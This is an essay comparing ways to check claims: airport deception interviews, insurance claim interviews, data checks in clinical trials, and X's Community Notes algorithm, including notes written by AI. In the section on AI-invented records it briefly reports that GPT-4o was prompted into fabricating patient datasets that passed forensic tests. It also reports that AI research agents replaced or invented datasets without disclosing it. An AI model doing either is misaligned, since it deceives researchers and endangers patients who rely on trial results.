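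Honest passengers don't seem to mind the new interview method. Dando and Ormerod surveyed 120 of them at London Heathrow, 60 for each method. Agents using the new method asked about 10 questions, compared with 27 for the old one, and passengers spoke about 203 words, compared with 26. Passengers rated the new method more enjoyable, at 4.48 out of 5 compared with 3.06, and about equally acceptable. A few were puzzled, and one wasn't sure whether it had been a security check. The researcher stood next to the passengers while they answered, which may have made them more polite about both methods.

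### What the trial leaves open

Small samples are a serious problem for some of the insurance research, but not for this trial. If each method faced around 200 mock passengers, as the slides indicate, chance would move the 66% by only about seven points either way. A bigger doubt is whether the mock passengers resembled real threats. They were 18 to 27 years old and knew they could lose at most £60. Mark Frank, a psychologist whom Bower interviewed, objects that people with so little to fear may not have shown the signs of nervousness that the standard method looks for. The trial may therefore have been unfair to that method.

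Ormerod and Dando answer that people behave differently from one another when they lie, so no single sign is reliable. The wider research on nonverbal cues supports them, and a 2013 US government audit found no evidence that the American programme for spotting suspicious behaviour worked. I find this a good explanation of the old method's poor score, but it doesn't show that the new method would catch 66% of people with more at stake. They might be easier to catch because they are afraid, or harder because they are better prepared.

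The kind of lie also matters. The mock passengers had false pasts, which questions about Oxford buses can expose. An attacker who really studied at Oxford and lies only about the purpose of the trip could answer nearly everything truthfully. The method would then depend on the agent asking about that purpose.

One group of agents had also just had two weeks of training and the other had not, so some of the gap could come from the trained agents paying closer attention, not from their questions. If so, one might expect them to get worse as the novelty wore off, but they got better. A trial that gave both groups equally long training in different methods would settle this.

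The two designers have a financial interest in the method. According to their slides, they market it through a company, Controlled Cognitive Engagement Ltd, and agents had used it on more than three million passengers by May 2015. The randomised design and the planted passengers limit how much that interest could have affected the results, since the agents could not choose whom they met. But the designers also ran the passenger survey and a later comparison with another interview method (Dando and Ormerod, 2019, *Noncoercive Human Intelligence Gathering*). No independent team appears to have repeated the airport trial.

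Outside experts disagreed about whether airports should adopt the new screening method immediately. In Inside Science's *New Airport Screening Method Catches More Than 20 Times As Many Liars* (2014), the deception researcher Tim Levine called the results "jaw-dropping" and wanted airports to start using the method while tracking how it performed. Judee Burgoon, who studies automated lie detection, wanted more validation first. Levine's position seems stronger to me, provided airports keep planting mock passengers, because the existing method caught almost nobody and the new one takes about as long. Continued testing would show whether the benefit lasts.

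### Liars who know the method

A lie-detection method that depends on secrecy may stop working once people read about it. Vrij et al. (2020) point out that anyone can find the research on model statements and complications online. A liar who reads it might invent complications such as a closed library or a late taxi. In *The Effect of Using Countermeasures in Interpreter-Absent and Interpreter-Present Interviews* (2022), Vrij, Leal and colleagues also expect liars to look up the interview protocols and the cues investigators listen for.

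The verifiability approach is better protected against liars who know how it works, because the interviewer explains it to everyone. Researchers first added that explanation to find out whether it would help liars beat the test. Harvey and colleagues report that it made the test more accurate, since honest people responded with more checkable details and liars did not. They also describe an experiment in which liars could have used real, checkable events to support a false story, but 60% did not. Counting checkable details also exposed most liars who had accomplices. When investigators asked pairs of people to show that they had been together, this method correctly classified 96% of lying pairs and 80% of honest pairs.

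These results come largely from the researchers who developed the approach, and they conflict with the experiment listed by Porter and colleagues in which liars did add checkable details. The participants were also mostly amateurs. Whether a habitual fraudster would include false details presumably depends on whether the insurer ever checks them. A false name works as well as a real one if the insurer only counts details, but it becomes risky if the insurer telephones even a random tenth of the people claimants mention.

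Knowing the method in advance seems to help liars less at the airport, because agents build the questions from what the passenger has just said. Inside Science reports that agents repeatedly caught some mock passengers who went through more than once, which is encouraging, although the article doesn't say how many tried. A passenger standing at a desk also can't easily look up the answer, whereas a claimant on the telephone can, and a claimant typing at home could ask a chatbot to write the whole statement, with named witnesses and a suitable number of complications. Harvey and colleagues' 90% came from typed statements, so I would trust that result least today.

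### Claims with photos that AI could have made

Insurers often ask for photographs of damage, and an image generator can now fake a photo of a dented car door as easily as one of a restaurant receipt. Participants in Tan and colleagues' study struggled to tell synthetic photographs from real ones. An interview lets the insurer ask about the event instead of judging the picture. However, none of the experiments above included AI-made photos, so the case for interviewing claimants who submit them rests on reasoning rather than measured results.

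Suppose a driver sends a photo of a dented door and says that another car hit it in a supermarket car park. An interviewer can ask where the car was parked, who else saw the damage and how the driver got home. The interviewer can then ask for evidence that should exist if the answers are true, such as a card payment at the supermarket, footage from the car park or an estimate from a garage that the insurer contacts itself. A person who generated the picture has to invent an event to go with it, and each checkable answer adds to what they must fake. A driver who passes off an old dent as a new one is harder to catch, because the supermarket trip may be real. An earlier photograph or a repair record would be better evidence in that case.

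The order of the questions matters if the insurer already has some of this evidence. In a technique researchers call the *strategic use of evidence*, the interviewer asks for a full account before revealing what they know. Suppose the car park's records show that the car left an hour before the claimed collision. An interviewer who begins with that fact lets a liar adjust the story to fit. If the interviewer asks about the afternoon first, an honest driver will usually give an account that matches the records, apart from ordinary mistakes, while a liar is more likely to contradict them. Vrij and colleagues report that liars' accounts fit the evidence less well under this kind of questioning, and that liars change their stories more often when they start to suspect the interviewer knows something.

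The same approach would work with the employee who claimed a $48 dinner in Denver. Before mentioning that no card payment matches the claim, a manager could ask where the employee ate, who was there and how they paid. An employee who really ate there might remember paying in cash and name a colleague who could confirm it.

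## Medical research: asking for patient records and visiting trial sites

Insurers and employers can check what people tell them against records, but medical journals have usually judged trials without seeing any. In a randomised controlled trial, researchers use chance to assign patients to treatments and then compare the groups. They send the journal a paper with averages for each group, and referees judge the trial from those. They don't usually send the *raw records*, the data from which they calculated the averages. These records include a spreadsheet with a row for each patient, as well as the underlying hospital notes, laboratory results and signed consent forms. A journal can ask for the spreadsheet, much as it can ask for the original files behind a suspicious image. The organisation running the trial can go further and do a process check by sending someone to the hospital.

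### What a spreadsheet reveals

By 2017, John Carlisle, an anaesthetist and an editor of the journal *Anaesthesia*, was so worried about false data that he began analysing every randomised trial the journal received. He reported on 526 of them in *False individual patient data and zombie randomised controlled trials submitted to Anaesthesia* (Carlisle, 2020). He counted data as false if they included copied rows, impossible values, wrong calculations or material from published papers, whether or not the authors knew. He called a trial a "zombie" if he thought its flaws would have led to a retraction had they been found after publication.

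| Carlisle's verdict | Trials with patient-level data (153) | Trials without it (373) |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Contains false data | 67 (44%) | 6 (2%) |
| Fatally flawed ("zombie") | 40 (26%) | 3 (1%) |

A typical paper described its patients at the start of the trial with about ten averages. The median spreadsheet had 4,559 cells, which gave Carlisle far more places to find a pattern that shouldn't be there. Suppose, to take an invented example, that a paper reports on eight surgical patients with an average age of 50.0 and an average weight of 75.5 kg, who first needed a painkiller after an average of 5.3 hours. Those figures look ordinary. This is the spreadsheet behind them:

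| Patient | Age | Weight (kg) | Hours to first painkiller |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 1 | 34 | 71.2 | 5.5 |
| 2 | 58 | 83.6 | 3.2 |
| 3 | 47 | 64.9 | 7.1 |
| 4 | 62 | 77.3 | 4.4 |
| 5 | 41 | 71.2 | 5.5 |
| 6 | 65 | 83.6 | 3.2 |
| 7 | 54 | 64.9 | 7.1 |
| 8 | 39 | 87.3 | 6.4 |

Patients 5, 6 and 7 have the same weights and times as patients 1, 2 and 3, in the same order, and each is exactly seven years older. One such match could be a coincidence, but three in a row almost certainly mean that someone copied the rows and changed the ages. This doesn't show in the averages because the copied patients have ordinary values. Carlisle found something similar in three trials by the same authors, where some participants appeared in more than one trial with a different age, height or weight. He noticed only when he compared the three spreadsheets.

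His methods were mostly simple. He coloured cells by value so that repeats stood out, sorted and plotted the columns, looked at the last digits, and used simulation to estimate how often chance would produce a given run of values. In one spreadsheet with 536 rows and 91 columns, he could see the copied blocks once he sorted the patients by age, height and weight.

A paper alone is occasionally enough to reveal false data. One trial reported 32 percentages, all based on even numbers of patients, and another got 21 of its 23 p-values wrong. Carlisle had also developed a statistical test that uses the table of patients' starting characteristics to check whether the groups differ by about as much as random assignment would produce, neither far more nor far less. But 84% of the trials in which he found false data gave an unremarkable result on this test (p above 0.01), so a journal that used it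 to decide which spreadsheets to request would miss most of those trials.

The test may also flag many sound trials. Klang and Olsson (2026), in *Distribution of combined p-values for baseline variables in a consecutive sample*, applied it to 568 published trials from all areas of medicine. It gave extreme results for 26.2% of them, compared with the 10% they expected by chance. Authors mixing up two common measures of spread could explain 32 of those 149 trials. The test also treats characteristics such as height and weight as unrelated. When Klang and Olsson instead assumed a correlation of 0.6 between all the characteristics in a trial, the share of extreme results fell to 12.5%, and at 0.8 it fell to 9.2%. Correlations that high between all characteristics seem unrealistic, so some of the excess is probably real, but it's hard to say how much.

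### How much of the gap is selection?

The spreadsheets added less than the contrast between 44% and 2% suggests, because Carlisle didn't choose the trials at random. Until March 2019 he requested data for only 16 of 314 trials, and he was already suspicious of those 16. The journal then began to ask routinely for data for trials from the countries that submitted the most papers, which it listed as Egypt, China, India, Iran, Japan, South Korea and Turkey. According to *Risk of bias and problematic trials* (Bramley, Hulman and Wanstall, 2024), it also asked for data for every trial it had provisionally accepted. After the change, 137 of 212 trials had a spreadsheet.

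This policy change allows a fairer comparison between all the trials submitted before it and all those submitted afterwards, with or without a spreadsheet. Carlisle found false data in 12 of 314 trials (4%) before the change and 61 of 212 (29%) after it. The share he judged fatally flawed rose from 3% to 17%. The mix of countries can't explain the increase, since the seven listed countries supplied 59% of submissions in both periods. If false data was as common in the earlier trials as in the later ones, about 90 of the earlier trials contained it, and he found 12 of those.

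The policy change wasn't an experiment, and Carlisle may have become more skilled or more suspicious over time. Still, a sevenfold increase is strong evidence that the spreadsheets revealed problems he couldn't see in the papers. He found false data in 59 of the 137 spreadsheets he received routinely under the new policy, nearly as high a rate as in those he requested because something looked wrong (8 of 16).

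Selection by country matters more for the verdict of "fatally flawed". By Carlisle's figures, 48 of the 108 spreadsheets submitted from the seven countries under the new policy contained false data (44%), as did 12 of the 29 from elsewhere (41%). Yet he judged 34 of the 108 fatally flawed, and only one of the 29. The false data from elsewhere may have been less serious, especially if editors had already provisionally accepted many of those trials. But Carlisle admits that he was more willing to condemn a trial if he already distrusted its authors, and he asks whether this way of working magnified a personal bias against submissions from China and Egypt.

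The journal's accompanying editorial, *Hundreds of thousands of zombie randomised trials circulate among us* (Ioannidis, 2020), applied the rates for the seven countries to their entries in an international trial registry and estimated that almost 90,000 trials were false. One journal's submissions are a weak basis for that estimate. For example, it assumes that all 6,668 registered Egyptian trials are false because all seven that Carlisle examined that year were. Ioannidis calls the sample biased.

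### Nobody has checked the verdicts

Carlisle says the most important problem with his paper is that it records his opinion. Ioannidis adds that no second analyst judged the same trials, so we don't know how often two careful people would agree. Bramley and his co-authors went back over 209 trials from the later period and reported that all 35 fatally flawed ones had patient-level data. They relied on the original investigations and did not have the spreadsheets, so this isn't independent confirmation.

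They did examine the manuscripts, though, and what they found would have given an experienced referee little to go on, even after a careful reading. The fatally flawed trials were about as large as the others, had similar results and were just as likely to have been registered in advance (94% and 93%). On a standard checklist for bias, 34% of them were rated high risk, compared with 44% of the trials with milder problems. Each of the 35 took place at a single hospital and they tended to have fewer authors, but neither feature was distinctive enough to identify them.

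Carlisle also missed things, some of which he found only on a second or third look at the same spreadsheet. In one paper, he did not notice repeated sequences of numbers in one treatment group until the fourth revision. When asked, the authors explained that an uncredited medical student had made the data up. The journal published another paper before requesting its data, and Carlisle later spent more than 24 hours on the spreadsheet.

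Ioannidis suspects that Carlisle mostly caught careless fabricators, such as those who pasted large blocks of data, and that more skilful ones went undetected. The 44% could therefore be too low, but it could also be too high because it includes honest mistakes and perhaps some odd patterns that arose by chance. *Anaesthesia* published two of the trials after the authors corrected what seemed to be minor, unintentional errors.

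To measure sensitivity and specificity, someone would have to mix fabricated spreadsheets with ones verified against hospital records, then give them all to several analysts who didn't know which were which. A checklist such as the IPD Integrity Tool would make this test easier to run. Its 31 items include checks for unusual patterns, implausible values and mismatches with the published paper. *Intrauterine human chorionic gonadotropin administration before embryo transfer (IHABT)*, a 2026 analysis that pooled patient-level data from several fertility trials, used the tool to decide which trials to trust. Much of what Carlisle did by eye, such as looking for duplicate rows, is also easy to automate.

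### Asking every author

*Ask, and it shall be given you* (Bramley, 2024) describes nine months in which the journal *Anaesthesia* asked for data from nearly every trial it sent to referees. An editor emailed the authors, with one reminder if they didn't reply. Of 68 groups, 59 (87%) supplied a spreadsheet of their data, although only 14 of the manuscripts had said that the data were available, either publicly or on request. Bramley thinks so many groups cooperated because they wanted the journal to accept their paper, and that the same people might ignore a stranger who asked after publication.

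Six groups (9%) replied that they had found errors in their own manuscripts and wanted to correct them. Another group withdrew its paper without supplying any data. All seven responded before anyone at the journal had opened a file. There was no comparison group, and some of the six might have found their mistakes anyway while revising. But asking for data takes unusually little work, and this benefit doesn't depend on the editor's ability to recognise a fake.

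Analysing the files takes more work. Carlisle told Ioannidis that he spent about three hours on each trial, which for 68 trials comes to roughly five weeks of full-time work. That seems reasonable for a journal whose papers influence how doctors treat patients, although Bramley, in *Requiring clinical trial patient level data when a manuscript is accepted*, says many journals may lack the staff or the expertise.

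A larger weakness is that rejected authors can submit to other journals. Carlisle found that 24 of the trials with false data had since been published, including 15 he had judged fatally flawed. *Anaesthesia* published three of the 24, so other journals presumably published the rest. Confidentiality rules stop editors from warning one another, and universities often investigated slowly or not at all.

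### Checking the spreadsheet against the hospital

The spreadsheet still comes from the people whose work is under review, so invented data can pass if they are consistent. To find out whether the patients and measurements were real, someone has to look at records that hospital staff made during treatment.

The sponsor, which is the company, university or public body responsible for a trial, has traditionally sent monitors to trial sites. Their main task is *source data verification*, which means comparing the entries on the trial's forms with the original notes. If a form gives a patient's blood pressure as 142, the nurse's chart should too. In some trials the monitors check every entry for every patient, which is slow and expensive.

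In *central statistical monitoring*, analysts at the coordinating centre compare the hospitals' data and look for oddities without visiting the sites. Kirkwood and Hackshaw (2011), in *Central statistical monitoring in clinical trials*, wrote programs to detect too many rounded numbers, dates that fell on weekends or holidays, and measurements suspiciously close to the average.

A sponsor can also combine the two approaches through *triggered visits*, sending monitors to hospitals that cross a preset threshold, such as having more than 5% of their entries missing or in doubt. More generally, *risk-based monitoring* means checking a trial more closely when the treatment is more dangerous or the results could more easily go wrong.

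### ADAMON: half the visits, similar violations

The best test of whether closer checking helps is ADAMON, a German study that Brosteanu, Schwarz and colleagues reported in *Risk-adapted monitoring is not inferior to extensive on-site monitoring* (2017). They randomly assigned 213 sites from 11 academic trials of low or intermediate risk to extensive or risk-adapted monitoring. At the extensive sites, monitors checked every entry for every patient. At the risk-adapted sites, they confirmed that patients existed and had consented, but checked further key data for only a sample, often 20% of patients. The extensive sites received 2.1 times as many visits per patient, and monitors spent 2.7 times as long there.

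Auditors then examined the files of 1,618 patients. They had no part in the trials and did not know which kind of monitoring each site had received. They looked for serious violations of the trial's rules or of good clinical practice, such as enrolling an ineligible patient or failing to measure the main outcome. They counted only violations that had not yet been corrected.

They found at least one serious violation for 64.2% of patients at the extensively monitored sites and 59.2% at the others. After adjusting for differences between trials and sites, the researchers found almost exactly equal results for the two methods. Extensive monitoring may still have helped, but at most it would have reduced the share of patients with a serious violation by about eight percentage points.

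One detail favours the extra visits. Sites must report serious adverse events, such as a complication that puts a patient in hospital, and sponsors rely on these reports to learn that a treatment is hurting people. The auditors found 23 events that extensively monitored sites had never reported, about 3 for every 100 patients, and 50 at the other sites, about 6 per 100. Extensive monitoring seems to have led sites to report some events late that they would otherwise not have reported at all. The researchers did not adjust these counts for differences between sites, so they are only a hint that the visits helped.

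### TEMPER: can central data show where to go?

If visiting every hospital is wasteful, sponsors need a way to choose which ones to visit. *Triggered or routine site monitoring visits for randomised controlled trials* (Stenning, Cragg and colleagues, 2018) tested whether central data could guide that choice in three large British cancer trials. Whenever the data triggered a visit to a hospital chosen by the trial team, the researchers paired it with a hospital in the same trial that had raised little concern, had a similar number of patients and had been running for about as long. Monitors visited both. If the triggers worked, the hospital chosen by the trial team should have had more problems than the other.

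Over 42 pairs, monitors found at least one new major or critical problem at 88.1% of the triggered hospitals and 81.0% of the others. The 7.1-point difference could easily be due to chance (95% confidence interval −8.3 to 22.5). However, many of the problems concerned "re-consent", where patients sign again after the information about a trial changes, often in minor ways. Before the first analysis, a committee that didn't know which visits were triggered had recommended a second comparison that excluded re-consent problems. That comparison showed a clear difference, with 85.7% for the triggered hospitals and 59.5% for the others.

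So the triggers probably carry some information. They are still a poor reason to skip a hospital, since well over half of the hospitals that raised little concern had a serious problem of another kind. The monitors also knew which visits were triggered and checked more consent forms on those visits. This probably doesn't explain the result, because the gap was larger when re-consent didn't count and was still 24 points when the researchers left out consent altogether.

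Cochrane's *New monitoring strategies for clinical trials*, a review of research up to March 2021, found only eight eligible studies of monitoring methods. It combined two of them to compare risk-based with extensive monitoring. Patients under risk-based monitoring were 3% more likely to have a major or critical finding, with a plausible range from 19% less likely to 33% more likely (risk ratio 1.03, 95% confidence interval 0.81 to 1.33). Extensive monitoring cost up to 3.4 times as much.

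The ratio for triggered versus regular visits was 1.83 (0.51 to 6.55). A higher ratio is better here, because triggered visits are supposed to find more problems. But the range runs from about half as many problems as regular visits find to more than six times as many, so we can conclude very little from it. Cochrane rated its certainty as moderate for the first comparison and low for the second.

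Trials have adopted remote checks faster than evidence for them has accumulated. The protocol for a 2026 trial of software that predicts cardiac arrest, *Clinical Effectiveness of AI-Based Cardiac Arrest Prediction System for General Ward Patients*, replaces outside auditors on site with central checks for completeness and consistency, citing the trial's minimal risk and current international guidance. In *A pilot randomised trial to compare live video versus document upload*, Dwivedi, Davies and colleagues (2024) tested these two ways of verifying records remotely in Australian hospitals, with time and acceptability among the outcomes. Such a pilot can help a sponsor choose a convenient method, but it can't replace a larger trial of whether remote checks catch the problems that site visits would.

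### More findings, but not necessarily safer patients

Monitors who check more records find more problems. In the ADAMON study, they reported problems for 61.6% of patients at the extensively monitored sites and 33.3% at the others. Among patients whose records they had fully checked, the rates were about the same, at 62.0% and 64.1%. The extensively monitored sites had more reported problems because monitors checked more patients there. Checking a sample would have told the sponsor roughly how well each trial was running.

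The same thing may explain a result from START, an international HIV trial that randomly assigned sites to receive annual visits or none, on top of central and local checks. Cochrane reports major or critical findings for 6.4% of participants at sites with visits and 3.8% at sites without. The visits presumably uncovered problems that existed in both groups. The visits cost about $2 million extra, and none of the problems missed at the other sites seriously affected patients' safety or the trial's results.

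Many findings also concern paperwork. Most of ADAMON's consent violations involved the date beside a signature, and the auditors saw no evidence that any patient had entered a trial unknowingly. Over 70% of the serious findings in TEMPER concerned consent. At a Swiss university hospital, *Generating evidence on a risk-based monitoring approach in the academic setting* counted 2,961 findings from 214 visits, and 95% of them were about administration or patients' rights.

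Errors in the data usually do little harm to a trial's conclusion if they are equally common in both treatment groups. If nurses at one hospital misread a few blood pressures at random, the averages become slightly less precise. A trial goes badly wrong when errors favour one treatment, for example because doctors guessed which patients would get the new drug and steered healthier people towards it. Comparing forms with patients' notes line by line isn't a good way to find this kind of bias.

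Correcting past mistakes also didn't stop new ones. ADAMON's monitors got sites to fix 69% of the consent problems the monitors reported, but patients who joined a site later had no fewer violations than those who joined earlier. Brosteanu and her co-authors blame much of this on trial rules that were too complicated or clashed with normal hospital practice. The proportion of patients with a serious violation ranged from 18% in one trial to 99% in another, which is hard to attribute to careless staff. Simpler rules would probably have prevented more violations than the extra visits did.

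Respect for patients matters even when it doesn't affect the results. A patient who isn't told about a newly discovered side effect has a legitimate complaint, and a monitor finding this out months later is a slow remedy. Stenning and her colleagues suggest that an immediate letter would sometimes be better than waiting for a signature at the next appointment. In a follow-up paper, *Assessing the potential for prevention or earlier detection of on-site monitoring findings* (2020), Cragg, Hurley and colleagues judged that feasible central processes could have prevented or detected 306 of TEMPER's 312 serious findings. They call this a best case. The estimate is based on their own judgement and a survey that 19% of recipients answered, and nobody has tried all the processes together.

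### Can AI invent the records too?

Carlisle's trials date from before chatbots, when inventing a few hundred patients by hand was tedious enough that people copied rows, but an AI model can generate every row from scratch. In late 2024, Taloni, Coco and several colleagues had OpenAI's GPT-4o generate patient data for three fictional eye studies, then ran the kind of statistical tests investigators use on suspect data. The first 12 datasets failed 34% of the tests. The researchers then gave a customised version of the model detailed instructions based on those failures. Its 12 datasets failed 4.6% of the tests, and four of them passed as authentic.

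Those four show that a dataset can pass the tests without coming from real patients. Nobody seems to know how many AI-made datasets journals receive. The experiment covered only invented data, so it didn't measure how often genuine datasets would fail the same tests. AI models have improved greatly since 2024, and a forger today would probably do better. The problem also extends beyond deliberate fraud. *The more you automate, the less you see*, a 2026 study of AI systems that carry out research, describes them replacing or inventing datasets without disclosing it in the final paper.

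*Scientific slop*, a 2026 commentary on AI and genomics, argues that forensic specialists are likely to fall behind people who fabricate data, because plausible data are easy to generate and slow to verify. This seems right for anyone who has only the spreadsheet. Requests for data will still prompt honest authors to find their own mistakes, but reviewers who look for the patterns Carlisle relied on will catch fewer and fewer dishonest ones.

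Records outside the researchers' control are harder to fake. An invented patient has no blood sample in the hospital laboratory, no prescription at the pharmacy and no appointment in the booking system, unless the forger can alter all of those records. Outside assessors of AI companies want internal records for a similar reason. Confirming that patients exist is a small part of monitors' work, and ADAMON's cheaper schedule kept it. A sponsor could therefore cut back on line-by-line checking and still keep its best protection against invented patients.

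A journal is in a weaker position because it has no right to see hospital notes. Even sponsors struggle to see them remotely. Cragg and colleagues asked trial staff about giving sponsors central access to hospitals' electronic records, and classed the idea as not feasible because of privacy and practical obstacles.

The monitoring trials are little help in estimating how much fraud a visit would catch, because they counted rule violations and planted no fake patients. Kirkwood and Hackshaw tested their central checks on a trial's data to which errors and fake patients had been added. Researchers could test visits the same way, by adding fake patients to the databases of hospitals that had agreed to take part and seeing whether monitors noticed that the hospitals had never treated them.

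## Community Notes: adding context to misleading posts

Someone who doubts a social media post can't require its author to provide evidence, the way a journal editor can require a spreadsheet before publishing a paper. But they can look for evidence elsewhere, such as an older copy of the photo or the official figure behind a claim. Community Notes, a feature of the social network X, lets volunteers gather this context once for everyone who sees the post.

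X, then called Twitter, began testing Community Notes in January 2021 under the name Birdwatch. Other companies have since copied it. *The trust-consensus paradox* (de la Fuente, Doctor and Hohlfeld, 2025) reports that Meta announced in January 2025 that it would replace its fact-checking programme on Facebook, Instagram and Threads with a system based on the same open-source algorithm, starting in the United States.

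### From a flag to a note

Suppose a post shares a photo of a flooded airport and says the flood happened yesterday. Readers who doubt it can flag the post to request a note. A volunteer finds the same photo in a news report from 2017 and writes a one-sentence note saying so, with a link. Other volunteers rate the note as helpful, somewhat helpful or not helpful. X shows the note to everyone, directly under the post, if enough volunteers "from different points of view" rate it helpful. Human writers can also propose notes on posts that nobody has flagged.

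An early version of the system counted votes, and a note needed 84% of its ratings to be "helpful". A large group of people with the same politics could reach that figure without convincing anyone else. Twitter's staff replaced the rule with an algorithm based on agreement between people who usually disagree. Their paper, *Birdwatch* (Wojcik, Hilgard and colleagues, 2022), describes this approach, which is called *bridging*.

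### How the algorithm scores a note

The algorithm predicts every rating from a few numbers:

$$\hat r_{un} = \mu + i_u + i_n + f_u f_n$$

Here $\hat r_{un}$ is the predicted rating that user $u$ gives note $n$, where 1 means helpful and 0 means not helpful. $\mu$ is the general tendency of raters to call notes helpful, and $i_u$ is how lenient the rater is. $f_u$ is the rater's viewpoint and $f_n$ is the note's slant. Their product is positive when they have the same sign, so the model predicts higher ratings for notes that lean the rater's way. $i_n$ is the note's helpfulness beyond what leniency and viewpoint explain, and X uses this score to decide whether to show the note.

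The algorithm infers people's viewpoints from which notes they have rated alike, without being given information about their politics. It represents each viewpoint as a number, and which side is positive is arbitrary. On X, negative values mostly go with left-leaning rating patterns and positive values with right-leaning ones, according to Li and Bakker (2026), in *AI Fact-Checking in the Wild*.

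The algorithm chooses all these numbers together, to make the following total as small as possible, where $r_{un}$ is the actual rating:

$$\sum_{u,n} (r_{un}-\hat r_{un})^2 + \lambda_i\Big(\mu^2+\sum_u i_u^2+\sum_n i_n^2\Big) + \lambda_f\Big(\sum_u f_u^2+\sum_n f_n^2\Big)$$

The first sum measures how wrong the predictions are. The rest penalises large values, with $\lambda_i = 0.15$ and $\lambda_f = 0.03$. Because the penalty on $i_n$ is five times the penalty on $f_n$, the model explains ratings by viewpoint where possible, and $i_n$ reflects only what remains. In the 2022 version, X showed a note if $i_n$ was at least 0.40 and marked it "not helpful" if $i_n$ was −0.08 or below. It labelled notes in between "needs more ratings".

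Consider two invented notes on the airport post. Note A says that the politician who posted the photo lies about every flood. Note B links to the 2017 news report. Ten people rate each note, and eight of them rate it "helpful". To simplify the arithmetic, assume that $\mu$ is 0.2, every rater is equally lenient ($i_u = 0$), and every viewpoint is either −1 or +1.

Eight raters at −1 find note A helpful and two at +1 do not. The best-fitting slant for this note is about −0.50. Once we know the slant, the score follows from a formula that Goyal, Arora and Goel (2026), in *Quality-Sensitive Matrix Factorization for Community Notes*, give for the standard model. With $N$ ratings, it is

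$$i_n = \frac{\sum_u (r_{un}-\mu-i_u-f_u f_n)}{N+\lambda_i}$$

A "helpful" rating from the −1 side leaves 1 − 0.2 − 0.50, or about 0.30. A "not helpful" rating from the +1 side leaves 0 − 0.2 + 0.50, also about 0.30. The ten remainders add up to 2.99. Dividing that by 10.15 gives note A a score of 0.29, so X doesn't show it.

Four of the five raters on each side rate note B "helpful", which makes eight "helpful" ratings in total. The note's slant is zero, so the raters' viewpoints don't account for any of its ratings. Eight remainders of 0.8 and two of −0.2 add up to 6.0. The note's score is 0.59, so X shows it.

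| Invented note | Ratings | Share "helpful" | Slant | Score | Result |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| A, attacks the politician | 8 of 8 on one side, 0 of 2 on the other | 80% | −0.50 | 0.29 | Needs more ratings |
| B, links to the 2017 report | 4 of 5 on each side | 80% | 0 | 0.59 | Shown |
| C, rated by one side only | 10 of 10 on one side | 100% | −0.67 | 0.13 | Needs more ratings |

Note C would have passed the old 84% rule easily. It does worst of the three under the new rule, because the model's data contain no evidence that anyone on the other side would like it.

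The score measures agreement rather than truth, so a correct note about a war or an election can fail because one side dislikes it. X has since added a filter that blocks notes whose early ratings split sharply along political lines. R Street Institute's *AI Writers on Community Notes* points out that the filter can block a note with majority support, so some of the most valuable corrections are the least likely to appear.

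### Effects on belief and sharing

Wojcik and colleagues showed potentially misleading posts to random samples of Twitter users, some with notes and some without. In their April 2022 survey, people who saw a note that the algorithm had selected were about 26% less likely to agree with the post's main claim. The effect did not differ significantly between Democrats and Republicans. In an earlier survey the reduction was 41%, but Twitter had used that survey to choose between algorithms, which tends to inflate the measured effect of the one chosen.

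The result depended on what people were asked. When the researchers asked whether the *post* was accurate, the notes had no significant effect. They suspect that many people accept that the post's claim is false but still call the post accurate because they feel it expresses a larger truth.

Twitter also ran a randomised test during ordinary use of the site. Users who saw a note on a post were 25–34% less likely to like or repost the post than users from whom Twitter hid the note.

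Slaughter and colleagues studied how notes affect a post's overall spread, using about 40,000 posts on which people had proposed notes. They compared posts after a note appeared with a "synthetic control", a weighted mix of other posts whose earlier spread had followed the same course. In the version they corrected in March 2026, reposts fell by 46.1% after X attached a note, but the reduction over the post's whole life was only 11.6%.

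Chuai, Pilarski and colleagues (2026) found the same pattern in a larger study, *Community-based fact-checking reduces the spread of misleading posts on X (formerly Twitter)*. They collected data on 237,180 posts that volunteers had fact-checked, which had been reposted over 431 million times in total. They matched posts that had a visible note with similar posts that did not and compared how reposts changed. Notes reduced reposts made after the note appeared by 61.2% on average, but total reposts by 14.9%. The effect was weaker for political posts and posts from influential accounts. Notes also raised the odds of users deleting their posts by 94.3%.

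Neither study assigned notes at random, so posts on which raters agree might have faded faster anyway. But Chuai and colleagues found that reposts in their two groups moved almost in parallel until the note appeared, and Twitter's randomised test found a smaller effect in the same direction. The difference in size isn't surprising, because preventing one repost also prevents later reposts by people who might have seen it, and a test that hides notes from individual users misses some of those.

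### Most notes come too late

The gap between 61.2% and 14.9% comes mainly from delay. In Chuai and colleagues' data, a post that eventually got a note typically received half of the reposts from its first 36 hours within 6.25 hours, but the median note appeared after 18.1 hours.

Dividing the total effect by the effect after the note gives a rough estimate of the share of a post's reposts that were still to come when the note appeared. That share was only 24% (14.9/61.2) in the study by Chuai and colleagues and 25% (11.6/46.1) in the study by Slaughter and colleagues. Chuai and colleagues estimate that total reposts would have fallen by 52.3% if every note had appeared two hours after the post.

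Raters cause some of the delay, but probably not most of it. R Street finds that notes written between September 2025 and March 2026 that received a verdict waited a median of about six hours for it. Chuai and colleagues' 18.1 hours comes from an earlier period, and one median can't simply be subtracted from the other, but the comparison suggests that more time passes before someone writes a successful note than while people rate it. Finding the post and gathering the context are therefore good places to look for time savings.

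### AI writers

Since September 2025, AI accounts have been writing notes too. X's *Community Notes* documentation describes how developers' software can search for eligible posts and propose notes on them. *An AI bot is now the top contributor to Community Notes* (Mantzarlis, 2025) reported that within three months a bot with the pseudonym Zesty Walnut Grackle had written 1,143 notes, more than any other contributor.

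Li and Bakker ran their own AI writer on X from November 2025 to January 2026. One model, Grok-4-fast, searched the web and X for evidence. A second, GPT-5-mini, decided whether the post needed a note and, if so, wrote it. The AI published 1,614 notes on 1,597 posts. People had written 1,332 notes on the same posts, and the researchers compared 108,169 ratings from 42,521 raters.

Raters of every political leaning preferred the AI notes, even though X labels them as AI-written. On average, 80% of left-leaning raters found an AI note helpful, compared with 68% for a human note. The figures were 90% and 77% among neutral raters, and 73% and 67% among right-leaning raters. The difference looks smaller when the same person rated both kinds of note on the same post. In 71% of those comparisons the rater gave both notes the same rating, and in the rest the AI note got the higher rating 54.4% of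 the time.

Surprisingly, X showed a smaller share of the AI notes (13.1%) than of the human ones (18.0%). Li and Bakker attribute this to timing. Their AI could write only about posts that enough people had already flagged, so on posts with both kinds of note, 66% of the human notes came first. Late notes collect fewer ratings, and the algorithm's penalty pulls the scores of notes with few ratings towards zero. Among notes with at least 30 ratings, the shares shown were about the same (27.9% of the AI notes and 27.0% of the human ones).

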